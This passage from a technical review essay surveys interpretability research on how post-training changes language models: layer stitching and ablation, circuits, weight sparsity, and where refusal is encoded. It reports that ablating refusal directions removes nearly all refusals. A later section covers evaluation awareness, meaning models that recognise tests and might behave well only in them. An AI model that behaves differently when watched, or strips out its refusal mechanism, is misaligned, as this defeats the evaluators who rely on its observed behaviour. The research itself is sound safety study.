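The models differed in the lower layers. In OLMo 2, swapping the summary's activations had no effect at any layer. In Apertus, inserting the SFT model's summary activations into the base model at layers 2 to 12 transferred 22–46% of the difference. The instruction before the summary also carried part of the change in the lower layers of both models.

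The models differed more on negated statements. The table shows how much of the improvement Laubrock could transfer to the base model by replacing only part of the prompt's activations.

| Layer | OLMo 2, statement | OLMo 2, after the statement | Apertus, after the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 36% | 96% |
| 12 | 82% | 37% | – |
| 14 | 67% | 52% | – |
| 16 | 33% | 97% | about 100% |

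In OLMo 2, the improvement first appeared mainly in the statement and then moved to the tokens after it. The base model's upper layers could correctly use the SFT model's representation of the statement. In Apertus, the statement's activations never transferred more than 23% of the improvement, and nearly all of it was already in the tokens after the statement by layer 10.

The default prompt put the question before the statement, so the question might have affected how OLMo 2 processed the statement. When Laubrock put the statement first, the statement's activations at layer 12 still transferred 75% of the improvement. SFT had therefore changed how OLMo 2 represents a negated statement, even before the model reads the question. Two models can thus show the same improvement from weights at similar depths, even though the change begins at different tokens.

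### Changing only the labels

To test what determines the direction of such a change, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 7B base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations. The training data for some versions also included 1,994 judgments about whether a person or an AI had written a news text. One of these versions was trained with correct labels, and another with random labels for the same texts.

| Test texts | Correct labels, d′ | Random labels, d′ |
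|---|---|---|
| New texts from the same news sources | 4.28 | 0.13 |
| Local newspaper articles | 2.18 | −0.06 |
| Textbook summaries | 1.39 | 0.03 |
| Short chat messages | −0.58 | −0.21 |

Fewer than 2,000 correctly labelled examples were enough to make the model good at a judgment it had previously failed, even for some kinds of text it had not trained on. But the same training made it worse on chat messages, because features that suggest AI writing in news tend to suggest human writing in chats. A probe trained on news in the base model also ranked the chats in reverse. Its scores correlated with the answers of models trained on correct labels (rank correlation 0.68), but not with those of models trained on random labels (0.04). The training had made the answers follow a distinction the base model already represented.

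In the same experiment, training with random labels reorganised the late layers considerably but hardly changed the model's answers to newspaper articles. Laubrock measured how far the activations had changed by training probes on one checkpoint and testing them on the other. At the tokens of the text, the probes worked almost as well across checkpoints as within one. At the final token, in the upper third of the network, they lost 2.09 in d′ on the newspaper articles after training with correct labels, 0.86 after training with random labels and 0.22 after training without any authorship examples.

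The study doesn't show which layers' weights produced the new judgments, because Laubrock did not stitch these models. It also doesn't explain why the official SFT made OLMo 2 worse at judging authorship. Training on the ordinary conversations alone did not reproduce that decline, perhaps because Laubrock used only about 2% of the original data and trained with LoRA.

### Does a late change work alone?

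*Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) recommends a test for any claim that a fine-tuning effect is in the late layers. The test combines the fine-tuned late layers with the base model's early layers, then with the fine-tuned early layers, and compares the late layers' effect in each case. If the effect is the same, the late layers produce it without relying on changes to the early layers, but if it is greater with the fine-tuned early layers, they rely on those changes. The model's responses can't show which is true, because models can learn identical responses with different dependencies between their early and late layers.

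Laubrock's authorship results for Apertus allow the same comparison, with the cut after layer 8. Replacing the base model's upper layers with the SFT model's improved the authorship judgments with either set of early layers. It raised d′ by 0.16 (from 0.43 to 0.59) with the base model's early layers, and by 0.46 (from −0.50 to −0.04) with the SFT model's, which had been trained together with the new upper layers. The decline from the base model to the SFT model came entirely from the first eight layers. Replacing those lowered d′ by 0.93 with the base model's upper layers and by 0.63 with the SFT model's.

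These scores are close to chance, so the sizes of the effects are uncertain. But comparing activations could not have revealed the pattern, because the upper layers' activations would differ from the base model's whether the early or the late weights were responsible.

Fine-tuning usually changes activations most in the late layers, but this is a poor guide to which weights produced a new behaviour or which ones to train. A developer who froze the first 16 layers of Apertus during SFT, believing that early layers hardly change, would have frozen the layers whose new weights corrected its judgments of negated statements, and the upper layers would have had to learn the correction in some other way.

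## Do the same layers stay necessary after post-training?

The layers that matter most for mathematics seem to stay the same after post-training. In two families of open models, the layers whose removal most harmed the base model's mathematical performance were also the most harmful to remove after instruction tuning, distillation and reinforcement learning. The roles of individual attention heads change more. After post-training, a model still uses most of the same heads for a task, but also uses some that it didn't use for that task before.

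### Switching off each layer in turn

In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) compared four versions each of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B: the base model, an instruction-tuned model, a model distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and one trained with RLVR. They ablated each layer in turn by setting its attention and MLP weights to zero, then tested the model on two sets of maths problems, GSM8K and the harder MATH500.

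Removing layer 23 reduced accuracy most in all four Qwen versions, while removing layers 15 and 18 reduced it most in the Llama versions. Removing these critical layers cut accuracy by 60–80%, and the same layers mattered most at every level of difficulty and in all seven branches of mathematics tested. They lie more than 80% of the way through Qwen's 28 layers but near the middle of Llama's 32, so their position isn't a general feature of transformers. Each family's critical layers probably became critical during pretraining and remained so after post-training.

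The first layers were essential too, but for a different reason. Removing layer 1 from Qwen, or either of the first two layers from Llama, left the model unable to write coherent text, whereas Qwen still wrote fluently without layer 23.

On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, no layer stood out in any of the versions. The most damaging single-layer removal lowered the score by only 10–30%.

Nepal and colleagues conclude that mathematical reasoning needs specialised layers and factual recall doesn't. Their sample answers suggest that these layers may be needed more for calculation than for reasoning, though two examples can't settle the matter. Asked how long it takes to read 120 pages at 8 pages per 20 minutes, two models with a layer removed still set out the right steps but got the arithmetic wrong. The base Qwen without layer 23 calculated 120 / 0.4 as 2,400 instead of 300, and Llama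 without layer 15 calculated 20 / 8 as 4.

Answer length also exaggerates the contrast with trivia. If removing a layer leaves each step of a solution with a 90% chance of being right, a ten-step solution is right only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), while a one-step answer is right 90% of the time. The small drops on TriviaQA are therefore weak evidence that factual recall works differently, and backup layers may also have compensated for some of the damage. However, answer length doesn't explain why layer 23 matters so much more than most other layers on the same problems.

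### Where the facts are

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared base models with their post-trained versions in four ways. They mainly used Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, with an SFT-only version and a fully post-trained "Instruct" version of each.

They first looked for where the model stores factual knowledge. They asked it whether a false statement, such as "The city of Seattle is in France", was true, and patched in activations from a true one, such as "The city of Paris is in France". Doing this for every token and layer showed which activations moved the answer towards "true".

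The maps for base and post-trained Llama were almost the same. Across seven sets of statements, the base model's map had a correlation of 0.981 to 0.998 with Instruct's and 0.979 to 0.998 with SFT's. One of the seven sets came from the text used for SFT, so the result isn't limited to facts missing from the later training data. Mistral's correlations were at least 0.97, except for one of −0.08. In that case, the SFT model called most false statements true, so almost any replacement appeared to work.

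These correlations make the maps look more alike than they are. Before comparing the maps, Du and colleagues set the lower half of each map's range to zero, which hides any change among the weaker locations. The base and Instruct maps for Llama still differed by up to 0.5 at single points, on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of the agreement is also inevitable, because the two statements differ only in the name of the city, so the lowest layers of any transformer can carry the difference only at the city's tokens. The depth at which the difference reaches the end of the prompt is more informative.

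Du and colleagues then moved activations between checkpoints. Activations from the base model nearly always worked in the post-trained model, but activations from the post-trained model often failed in the base model. Apparently, post-trained models can still use the old encoding of a fact and also develop new encodings that the base model can't use. Laubrock, however, successfully moved activations for negated statements from SFT models into their base models.

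### Truth, refusal and confidence

Even the encoding of truth persisted through post-training. Du and colleagues computed a direction from false to true by subtracting a model's average activation for false statements from its average for true ones. The directions in base, SFT and Instruct Llama were very similar. On six sets of statements, a probe built from the base model's direction classified the Instruct model's activations about as well as the Instruct model's own probe did, with differences ranging from 2.3 percentage points worse to 3.8 points better. Adding or subtracting the base model's direction also changed the Instruct model's true-or-false answers as effectively as using the Instruct model's own direction.

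The result was different for refusal. Du and colleagues found a refusal direction in the same way, by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, and removed it from the post-trained model's activations. The table shows how often the model still refused harmful requests.

| Post-trained model | Nothing removed | Its own direction removed | Base model's direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98% | 1% | 95% |
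| Gemma 2 9B | 98% | 0% | 87% |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B | 85% | 4% | 13% |

In Llama and Gemma, the base model's direction had little effect. In Qwen, it removed most of the refusals, although Du and colleagues count Qwen as a failure too. But adding it to harmless requests made Qwen refuse only 27% of them, compared with 68% for Qwen's own direction.

The best layer for extracting the refusal direction was the same before and after post-training in all three families (layer 11 in Llama, 23 in Gemma and 13 in Qwen). So the location can stay the same while the encoding changes. For Llama, part of the apparent change in encoding may come from the method, because the base direction came from the fourth-to-last token of the prompt and the Instruct direction from the last. Both of Gemma's directions came from the last token, yet the base direction still had little effect.

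The fourth comparison concerned confidence, which often changes in post-training. Du and colleagues studied "entropy neurons", which are in the last MLP and make a model more or less certain without changing which token it ranks first. They identified ten in each model, and eight to ten of them were the same before and after post-training. The neurons' properties had also barely changed, so the difference in confidence must come from something other than these neurons.

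### A circuit that gained heads

Du and colleagues' maps show where information is, but not which components process it. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) traced those components for one simple task. The prompt lists seven objects and their boxes (e.g. "The apple is in Box F") and ends with "Box F contains the", which the model should complete with "apple".

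In Llama-7B, a 2023 model, researchers found a circuit of 72 attention heads in four groups. The first group seems to collect information about each statement. The second identifies the position of the correct object in the list, the third passes that position to the end of the prompt, and the fourth retrieves the object at that position.

Prakash and colleagues then tested the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of the model. They replaced the output of each of the remaining heads with its average and left the MLPs unchanged.

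| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy of whole model | Accuracy with only the 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | – | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

Guessing among the seven objects gives 14% accuracy, and random sets of 72 heads scored almost zero. The original 72-head circuit worked better in the two models trained on arithmetic than in Llama-7B, but it no longer accounted for everything the model could do. Searching those two models from scratch turned up circuits of 175 heads that included nearly all of the original 72. The new heads performed the same four functions as the old ones.

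Copying the outputs of the fetching heads from the arithmetic-tuned models into Llama-7B was enough to raise its accuracy to that of the tuned models. The rest of Llama-7B could therefore use the improved outputs without retraining, which is good evidence that the heads still did the same job in a compatible encoding.

In 2023, Jain and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using Tracr, a tool that turns a hand-written program into the weights of a transformer, so researchers know exactly how the model works before fine-tuning. According to Prakash and colleagues' summary, fine-tuning rarely altered the model's existing abilities and mostly added a thin "wrapper" on top of them. Both are early studies of simple tasks, and neither covers the long reinforcement learning that produces today's reasoning models.

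### Most of the change comes with SFT

One stage of post-training may change a model much more than the others. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) compared the four public checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B on another test that requires keeping track of pairs. The prompt assigns a task to each of several entities, adds distracting text, and ends with a question about one entity's task.

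| Checkpoint | Failures in 400 trials | Share of remaining failures removed |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 194 | – |
| After SFT | 58 | 70% |
| After DPO | 49 | 16% |
| After RLVR | 48 | 2% |

Post-training removed 146 failures, 136 of them during SFT. SFT came first, when there were the most failures to fix, but it also removed a larger share of the failures present when it began than any later stage did. The accuracy of a fresh probe for the right answer also rose during SFT, from 79% to 95%, and then levelled off.

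In the same model, Laubrock's authorship scores also changed mainly with SFT. But both results come from a single series of checkpoints, whose stages differ in data as well as training method. Ravulapalli and Chadha stress that their comparison can't isolate the effect of any one method. Their comparison also doesn't show which layers changed.

If the later stages change the model little, it is less surprising that layers keep their roles through them. SFT is the harder test. Both the instruction-tuned and the distilled models had gone through it, since they learned from example answers, and the same layers remained critical for mathematics in both.

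### How few weights reinforcement learning changes

Layers might keep their roles through reinforcement learning because it leaves most weights unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared the weights of public models before and after reinforcement learning, including preference methods such as DPO. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights were unchanged, versus only 6–15% after SFT. The changed weights were spread evenly across the layers.

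When two models were retrained by updating only the weights that had changed the first time, they ended up nearly identical to the originals in both accuracy and weight values.

However, the number of unchanged weights depends on how "unchanged" is defined. These models store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Mukherjee and colleagues treated a weight as unchanged if it had moved by 0.00001 or less, so a weight of 0.0005 can change by 1.5% and still count as unchanged.

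*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a tolerance that scales with the size of the weight and found that 36–92% of weights were unchanged after RLVR and 0.6–18.8% after SFT. Its figures for two models are directly comparable with those in *Sparsity Curse*, which used a fixed tolerance.

| Model trained with RLVR | Unchanged, fixed tolerance | Unchanged, scaled tolerance |
|---|---|---|
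| DeepScaleR 1.5B | 77.4% | 53.8% |
| DeepCoder 1.5B | 70.3% | 45.5% |

Even the lower figures partly reflect rounding. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared, because many weights had been receiving updates too small for bfloat16 to record.

SFT and RLVR still differ, though. A weight matrix amplifies its input more in some directions than in others. Zhu and colleagues found that SFT tends to change the weights that matter most for the most amplified directions, while RLVR mostly avoids those weights and rotates the directions less. That smaller rotation is a better reason to expect a layer to keep working as it did after RLVR than the number of unchanged weights.

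The number of weights that change seems to depend more on the training text than on the method. Even with SFT, 91% of the weights stayed the same when Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned a model on correct answers it had written itself. DPO on text unlike the model's own left only about 7% unchanged. A model needs only small adjustments to learn from its own text, which is what it usually trains on in reinforcement learning.

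Small updates can't fully explain why the same layers stay critical. In the 1.5B model that DeepSeek distilled from R1, only 2.8% of the weights matched those of the original Qwen. The 7B and 8B models distilled from R1 kept their critical layers, even though the same kind of training probably changed nearly all their weights too. A change to nearly every weight can still be small overall, so it would help to measure the size of the change in each layer.

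Longer reinforcement learning may change more of the weights. Zhu and colleagues compared several models that started from the same 1.5B checkpoint. In three trained only on maths or code, 45–54% of the weights were unchanged, compared with 36–38% in two trained on a broader mixture, one of them for more than 3,000 steps. These models differ in their data as well as their training length, but the share of changed weights also grew within single runs in Mukherjee and colleagues' experiments and in *Sparsity Curse*. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a partial counterexample, since 86% of its weights counted as unchanged under the fixed tolerance after about 8,000 steps.

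### Heads that appear during reasoning training

The clearest evidence against stable roles comes from attention heads. *Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) looked for the circuits that small Qwen and Llama models use on competition maths, before and after reasoning training. After distillation, the circuit still included about two-thirds of the heads and all the MLPs from the base model's circuit, but it also included many new heads.

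SFT on worked solutions also added heads steadily. In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, about half of the new heads had appeared by step 100, most of them in the middle and late layers. In Llama-3.2-1B, they were in the early and middle layers. GRPO, a common algorithm for RLVR, added only a few heads at a time to the Qwen model. These appeared and disappeared as the reward fluctuated, and few of them were ones SFT had also added. GRPO added many more heads to the Llama model, possibly because that model started out worse at maths.

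To see whether the new heads mattered, Park and colleagues switched off 5 to 10 of them in models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The table gives scores on two years of AIME, a competition with 30 problems a year.

| Heads switched off | 1.5B, 2024 | 1.5B, 2025 | 7B, 2024 | 7B, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 26.6% | 40.0% | 43.3% |
| New heads | 26.6% | 16.6% | 53.3% | 46.6% |
| Heads found only in the base model's circuit | 30.0% | 23.3% | 53.3% | 43.3% |

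Each problem counts for 3.3 points, so without its new heads the smaller model solved one fewer problem on the 2024 test and three fewer on the 2025 test. The larger model solved four more problems on the 2024 test and one more on the 2025 test without its new heads. With so few problems, these results don't show that the heads are necessary for reasoning.

Switching off about ten of the heads that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained in SFT did far more damage and often brought scores close to zero. But switching off heads with no special role in maths can have the same effect. In the distilled 1.5B model, switching off heads from a trivia circuit reduced every score to zero.

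Some of the new heads may produce the chatty style of reasoning text and contribute nothing to the mathematics, because Park and colleagues found each circuit by contrasting two styles of answer. For the base model, they looked for the circuit that favours a textbook opening, such as "To determine the molecular", over a chatty one, such as "Okay, so I have this problem". For the reasoning model, they reversed the contrast.

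Still, the same layers could stay necessary even if post-training adds new heads. The entity-tracking circuit more than doubled in size while its original heads kept the same functions. Similarly, a Qwen model could gain a dozen heads in layer 20 and still depend most on layer 23.

### Does a critical layer still do the same work?

Removing a layer shows how much a model's performance depends on it, but not what the layer does. Suppose layer 23 multiplies numbers in the base model, but after reinforcement learning an earlier layer multiplies them and layer 23 copies the result into the answer. Removing layer 23 would ruin both models' performance at mathematics, even though the layer's role had changed.

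The weight updates give some reason to take this possibility seriously. *Sparsity Curse* found that when two models were trained with RLVR from the same starting point, their updates to any given layer were nearly orthogonal. Zhu and colleagues found that separate runs tend to change the same weights, with an overlap of about 58% in one layer, compared with about 43% expected by chance. These results are compatible because orthogonal updates can change the same weights, as (1, 1) and (1, −1) do. Two training runs could therefore preserve the same critical layer while changing it in unrelated ways.

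To start finding out what the layers do, Nepal and colleagues removed only the attention or only the MLP from layers of the instruction-tuned models. Both contributed to the damage at Qwen's layer 23 and Llama's layer 15, but at Llama's layer 18 nearly all of it came from removing the MLP. Repeating this in the base, distilled and RLVR models would show whether the division between attention and MLP within each layer is also stable.

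A stronger test would be to replace the RLVR model's layer 23 with the base model's. If the RLVR model still solved the problems it had learned to solve, the base model's layer would be performing the function the RLVR model requires, in an encoding the other layers could use. If accuracy fell sharply, either the layer's function or its encoding must have changed, and stitching with an adapter could help distinguish these explanations.

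## Does preference and safety training relocate refusal?

Different methods of training a model to refuse all seem to produce the refusal in its late layers. The methods differ in which direction encodes refusal, the depth at which that signal is strongest and, in one model, which kind of component matters most. Later training mostly keeps the direction SFT established, even when the model starts refusing less often.

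### Why refusal is the hard case

Post-training mostly works on abilities that the base model already has, such as arithmetic or telling true statements from false ones. But base models rarely refuse. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) found that the base version of Gemma 2 9B gave harmful answers to 72% of 420 harmful prompts. The other 28% weren't necessarily refusals, since base models often give off-topic answers.

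Training therefore has to build a refusal mechanism, or connect one to something the model already represents, most obviously harm. Web text describes many crimes and dangers, and a model that predicts such text has to represent them somehow. According to Nguyen and colleagues' summary, Jiachen Zhao and colleagues reported in 2025 that models encode the harmfulness of a request separately from refusal. Safety training could leave the representation of harm in place and only link it to refusal, and different methods could build that link in different layers. This might be why Du and colleagues could carry over the base model's truth direction but, in Llama and Gemma, not its refusal direction.

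### Three methods, the same base models

Nguyen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3-8B to refuse by three methods, starting from the base model each time. One method was ordinary SFT on 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 safety-related ones. Another was a variant of SFT that used the same prompts, but its example answers included reasoning about whether the request was safe.

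The remaining method, ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization), needs a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻ for each prompt. It adds a penalty to the usual SFT loss on the preferred answer:

penalty = −β log σ(log [odds(y⁺) / odds(y⁻)]), with odds(y) = p(y) / (1 − p(y)).

Here p(y) is the probability the model gives to the answer, averaged over its tokens, σ is the logistic function and β sets the weight of the penalty. If both answers are equally likely, the penalty is 0.69β. If the preferred answer's odds are four times the other's, it is 0.22β. ORPO trains the model on the preferred answer and the preference at the same time, whereas DPO and RLHF usually come after SFT.

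Each cell in the table gives the share of harmful prompts that the model answered harmfully, then the share of harmless but alarming-sounding prompts that it refused.

| Model | Base | SFT | SFT with reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66% / 6% | 34% / 60% | 7% / 43% | 1% / 34% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 72% / 0.4% | 31% / 36% | 8% / 1% | 0% / 32% |
| Qwen3-8B | 33% / 17% | 7% / 62% | 4% / 24% | 4% / 32% |

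Since the methods didn't produce equally cautious models, some of the internal differences may reflect how readily a model refuses rather than how it learned to refuse. The data also differed somewhat, because ORPO requires rejected answers and so used a separate set of 11,179 prompts. Nguyen and colleagues used a single random seed, so we don't know how much two runs of the same method would differ.

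### A different direction for each method

Nguyen and colleagues used 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts to compute refusal directions in the same way as Du and colleagues. In all three models, each training method produced a direction that differed from the base model's and from those of the other methods. The SFT and ORPO directions were closer to each other than either was to the direction in the model trained with reasoning.

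In Gemma, the three directions partly converged in layers 13 to 21, after which the cosine similarity between the SFT and ORPO directions fell slowly from 0.8 to 0.72. In Qwen, only the SFT and ORPO directions converged in the middle layers. Llama showed the weakest convergence of the three models.

The choice of prompts doesn't explain the gap in Gemma. When Nguyen and colleagues resampled the prompts, the directions they found for the same checkpoint mostly had a similarity above 0.9. The exception was post-trained Qwen, where similarity fell to 0.7–0.8 in the early and middle layers, so small differences between methods in those layers mean little.

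The reasoning models may differ from the others because they decide later whether to refuse. After this training, Gemma and Qwen wrote out their reasoning before answering, whether or not the request was harmful. A direction measured at the end of the prompt, before that reasoning starts, would capture the model's recognition of harm more than its decision about refusing. But timing can't be the whole explanation, because Llama didn't always write out its reasoning, especially for direct harmful requests, and its direction still differed.

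Nguyen and colleagues also measured how strong the refusal signal was in each layer. They took the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts, then divided its length by the typical length of an activation in that layer, because activations are longer in late layers. The table lists the layers where this ratio was highest.

| Model | SFT | SFT with reasoning | ORPO |
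|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) | 22–27 | Gradual rise, no sharp peak | 22–27 |
| Qwen3-8B (36 layers) | 22–30 | Gradual rise to 31–35 | 22–30 |
| Gemma 2 9B (42 layers) | 27–31 | 24–26 and 36–37 | Late layers |

Nguyen and colleagues call the peaks in Llama and Qwen mid-layer, but they lie roughly 60–85% of the way through the network. Adding reasoning to SFT moved Qwen's peak later by about a fifth of the network's depth. This is the clearest sign of relocation in the study, but a strong signal at a given depth doesn't show that the model uses it there.

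### Late layers under every method

To find out which layers affect refusal, Nguyen and colleagues patched activations from a harmless prompt into a run on a harmful prompt, one layer at a time. They measured how far each patch moved the model's choice between a refusing and a complying token towards its choice on the harmless prompt. The effect peaked in the late layers for every method and model.

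Some of that agreement is inevitable because little computation remains near the output. Replacing the final token's activations there nearly determines the next token, regardless of which layers determined whether the model would refuse. The depth at which the effect starts to rise is more informative. In Llama, the effect was lowest at layer 12 under both SFT and ORPO and then rose gradually, so refusal seems to have developed across roughly the same layers under both methods.

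The first layer also had a positive effect in every model except Gemma trained with reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues take this as a sign that pretraining had already supplied concepts of harm. I find this weak evidence, because the two prompts contain different words and the first layer would differ for that reason alone.

Adding the refusal direction at different layers gave better evidence that the layers with the strongest signal differ from the layers with the largest patching effect. In Gemma trained with reasoning, adding it at layers 22–26, where the signal was strongest, cut harmful answers on one set of prompts from 36% to 17%. Adding it at the later layers where patching had the most effect cut them only from 38% to 33%. In Qwen after SFT, the same comparison gave falls of 27 and 11 percentage points.

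A push at an earlier layer passes through more of the network, so it would have a larger effect anyway. In Qwen, it also cut accuracy on general exam questions from 59% to 30%, so some of the apparent caution may just be damage to the model. But the results are consistent with the model detecting harm first and then acting on it. That order appeared in Gemma after SFT with or without reasoning, and in Qwen after SFT or ORPO. The two sets of layers overlapped in Gemma after ORPO and in Qwen trained with reasoning, so how separate the steps are depends partly on the training method.

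### From an attention head to MLPs

Nguyen and colleagues patched individual attention heads and MLPs within the five layers with the largest effects. A positive score means the component promotes refusal, and a negative score means it works against refusal.

In Llama after SFT, the most influential component was head 25 in layer 30, which worked against refusal with a score of −0.33. After SFT with reasoning, it was the MLP in layer 31, the last layer, with a score of +0.90. Under ORPO, several MLPs shared the effect. Head 25 still worked against refusal in these last two models, but less strongly (−0.20 and −0.15).

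Causal influence shifted from attention to MLPs but stayed at nearly the same depth. An attention head that suppressed refusal lost influence, and MLPs at most one layer away gained some. In the other two models, an MLP had the most influence regardless of the method.

| Model | SFT | SFT with reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Layer 30, head 25 | Layer 31, MLP | Layer 29, MLP |
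| Gemma 2 9B | Layer 40, MLP | Layer 39, MLP | Layer 38, MLP |
| Qwen3-8B | Layer 32, MLP | Layer 31, MLP | Layer 32, MLP |

For SFT and ORPO, the small differences between layers in Gemma are probably noise. All the components scored between +0.24 and +0.47, and their ranking changed a lot when the researchers resampled the prompts. Even two runs of the same Gemma checkpoint differed in whether they refused 18 of the 256 harmless prompts.

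Nguyen and colleagues conclude that training on reasoning produces a distinct kind of refusal circuit, largely independent of the model's architecture. Their component scores only partly support this. MLPs dominate in all three reasoning models, but in Qwen they also dominate under the other training methods. The leading MLP promotes refusal in Llama but works against it in Gemma (−0.44) and Qwen (−0.36).

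Because the search covered only the five layers with the largest effects, it couldn't have found an important component much earlier in the network. If a method had changed how layer 10 recognises harm, the search would have detected only the effects on the late layers. Laubrock's stitching experiments traced late changes in other judgments to earlier layers, but nobody has yet run such experiments on these refusal models.

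### After SFT, the direction barely moves

The three methods each started separately from a base model, so each had to teach the model to refuse. In an ordinary pipeline, DPO and reinforcement learning start from a model that SFT has already taught to refuse, so there is much less need for a new encoding.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, followed a different safety-relevant property through such a pipeline, namely a model's recognition that someone is testing it. This matters for safety because a model that recognizes tests might behave well only in them. They took 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the model was apparently talking to a real user or an evaluator, and subtracted the average activations. The resulting direction also separated real conversations from benchmark questions it had not been fitted to, with an AUC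 above 0.7 at the best layer.

They computed this direction in the Olmo 3 base models and after SFT, DPO and the final reasoning stage, which uses reinforcement learning.

| Checkpoints compared | Cosine similarity | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| Base and post-trained, 7B | 0.72 | 44° |
| Base and post-trained, 32B | 0.83 | 34° |
| Any two of SFT, DPO and final | At least 0.998 | At most 4° |

Nearly all the rotation therefore happened during SFT. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, found a similar pattern for refusal in OLMo 2 1B. The base model hardly refuses, and the refusal directions from SFT onwards stay closely aligned with the final model's.

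The figure of 0.998 probably slightly overstates how little the later stages change the direction. With short prompts that differ only in a few words, the direction may partly encode the words themselves, and later stages would probably change little about how a model represents "evaluator". The 44 degrees between base and post-trained models may instead overstate the change, if the chat format around the prompts affects a post-trained model's representations much more than a base model's. But both effects would have to be large to explain the gap between 4 degrees and 34.

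These results are compatible with the different directions that Nguyen and colleagues found. If two branches each rotate the base model's refusal direction by 40 degrees, the resulting directions can be anywhere from 0 to 80 degrees apart, depending on which way each one turns. If DPO then makes a much smaller update to one branch, the direction stays close to that branch's. The training that first teaches a model to refuse therefore affects how refusal is encoded more than the number of later stages does.

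### A stable direction with changing effects

A direction can stay nearly the same while its effect on a model's answers changes. Heidari and colleagues pushed the Olmo 3 models' activations towards the evaluation side of the direction and had another model score, from 0 to 3, how clearly the answers mentioned being in a test. In the 7B model, the largest effect grew with each training stage, reaching about 0.7 points at the end. In the 32B model, the effect was strongest before post-training, fell after SFT, hardly changed with DPO and then rose to about 0.2. From SFT onwards, the direction itself was almost identical.

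The 32B model also became more likely to mention unprompted that it might be in a test. At least a weak sign of this appeared in 0.9% of answers from the base model, 3.4% after SFT, 3.8% after DPO and 6.1% after the final stage. The final stage therefore changed how the model used the information far more than how it encoded it.

Refusal can change a lot after SFT too. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026, *Similar Models Learn Differently*) gave copies of a partly trained OLMo 2 1B model different text for the last 500 million tokens of pretraining, about 1% of the number it had already seen. One copy got ordinary web text, and another got descriptions of harmful requests with unsafe draft answers and critiques of them. After identical SFT, both refused harmful requests about equally often.

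| Training after SFT | Fall in refusals, web text | Fall in refusals, safety text |
|---|---|---|
| DPO for general helpfulness | 32.2 points | 24.0 points |
| GRPO on finding greatest common divisors | 16.9 points | 6.1 points |

Both kinds of training made the models refuse less, although neither was related to safety. The safety text helped only when it came last. DPO removed far more refusals from a version that saw the safety text before the additional web text than from one that saw it after. The safety text's effect also shrank to about half a point when it made up only 0.01% of pretraining.

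Lu and colleagues measured only behaviour, so their results don't show what happened in any layer. The models might have become worse at detecting harm, or they might have detected it as well as before but refused less readily. If so, the refusal direction could stay the same while the late layers required a stronger signal along it to produce a refusal. Measuring the direction and the patching effects in both models before and after DPO would distinguish these explanations. It might also show how the models differed internally after SFT, when they behaved alike.

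### Where preferences become readable

*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, 2026) compared six kinds of preference training on three small models. PPO, the classic RLHF algorithm, and GRPO train a model on answers it generates itself. DPO, SimPO and ORPO use fixed pairs of answers, and KTO uses single answers labelled good or bad. The study calls its starting models "base models", but they were already instruction-tuned, so its results show what preference training adds after instruction tuning.

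Sinha and colleagues trained a separate probe at each layer to tell the preferred answer from the rejected one. The table lists the layer with the most accurate probe and that probe's AUC.

| Training | SmolLM3-3B (36 layers) | Llama 3.2 3B (28 layers) | Qwen3-4B (36 layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 19 (0.85) | 11 (0.91) | 24 (0.94) |
| PPO | 18 (0.85) | 11 (0.91) | 22 (0.94) |
| GRPO | 19 (0.90) | 13 (0.96) | 20 (0.97) |
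| SimPO | 18 (0.85) | 11 (0.91) | 24 (0.94) |
| DPO | 18 (0.85) | 13 (0.88) | 20 (0.91) |
| ORPO | 18 (0.86) | 25 (0.86) | 22 (0.91) |
| KTO | 22 (0.97) | 24 (0.98) | 25 (0.99) |

In most cases, the best layer moved by no more than four layers. The large exceptions were Llama trained with ORPO and with KTO, where it moved from layer 11 to the last fifth of the network.

Such a jump can occur without the preference signal moving. The probes' accuracy tended to peak twice, once before the middle of the network and once after it. If training slightly lowers the early peak or raises the late one, the best layer switches from the early peak to the late one, though preferences remain readable at both. ORPO had also badly damaged this Llama model, whose average score on a conversation test fell from 6.3 to 2.1 out of 10, so results from its layers may not apply to successful preference training.

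The differences between methods are hard to interpret for other reasons too. ORPO's learning rate was ten times that of DPO, SimPO and KTO. All the runs used LoRA and changed only the attention weights. The AUCs for PPO and SimPO barely differ from those of the untouched models, so the PPO and SimPO runs may have changed the models very little. Sinha and colleagues sampled the answers for each method's probes from the version of the dataset made for that method. KTO's version doesn't pair answers in the same way, which could make its probes look better than they are.

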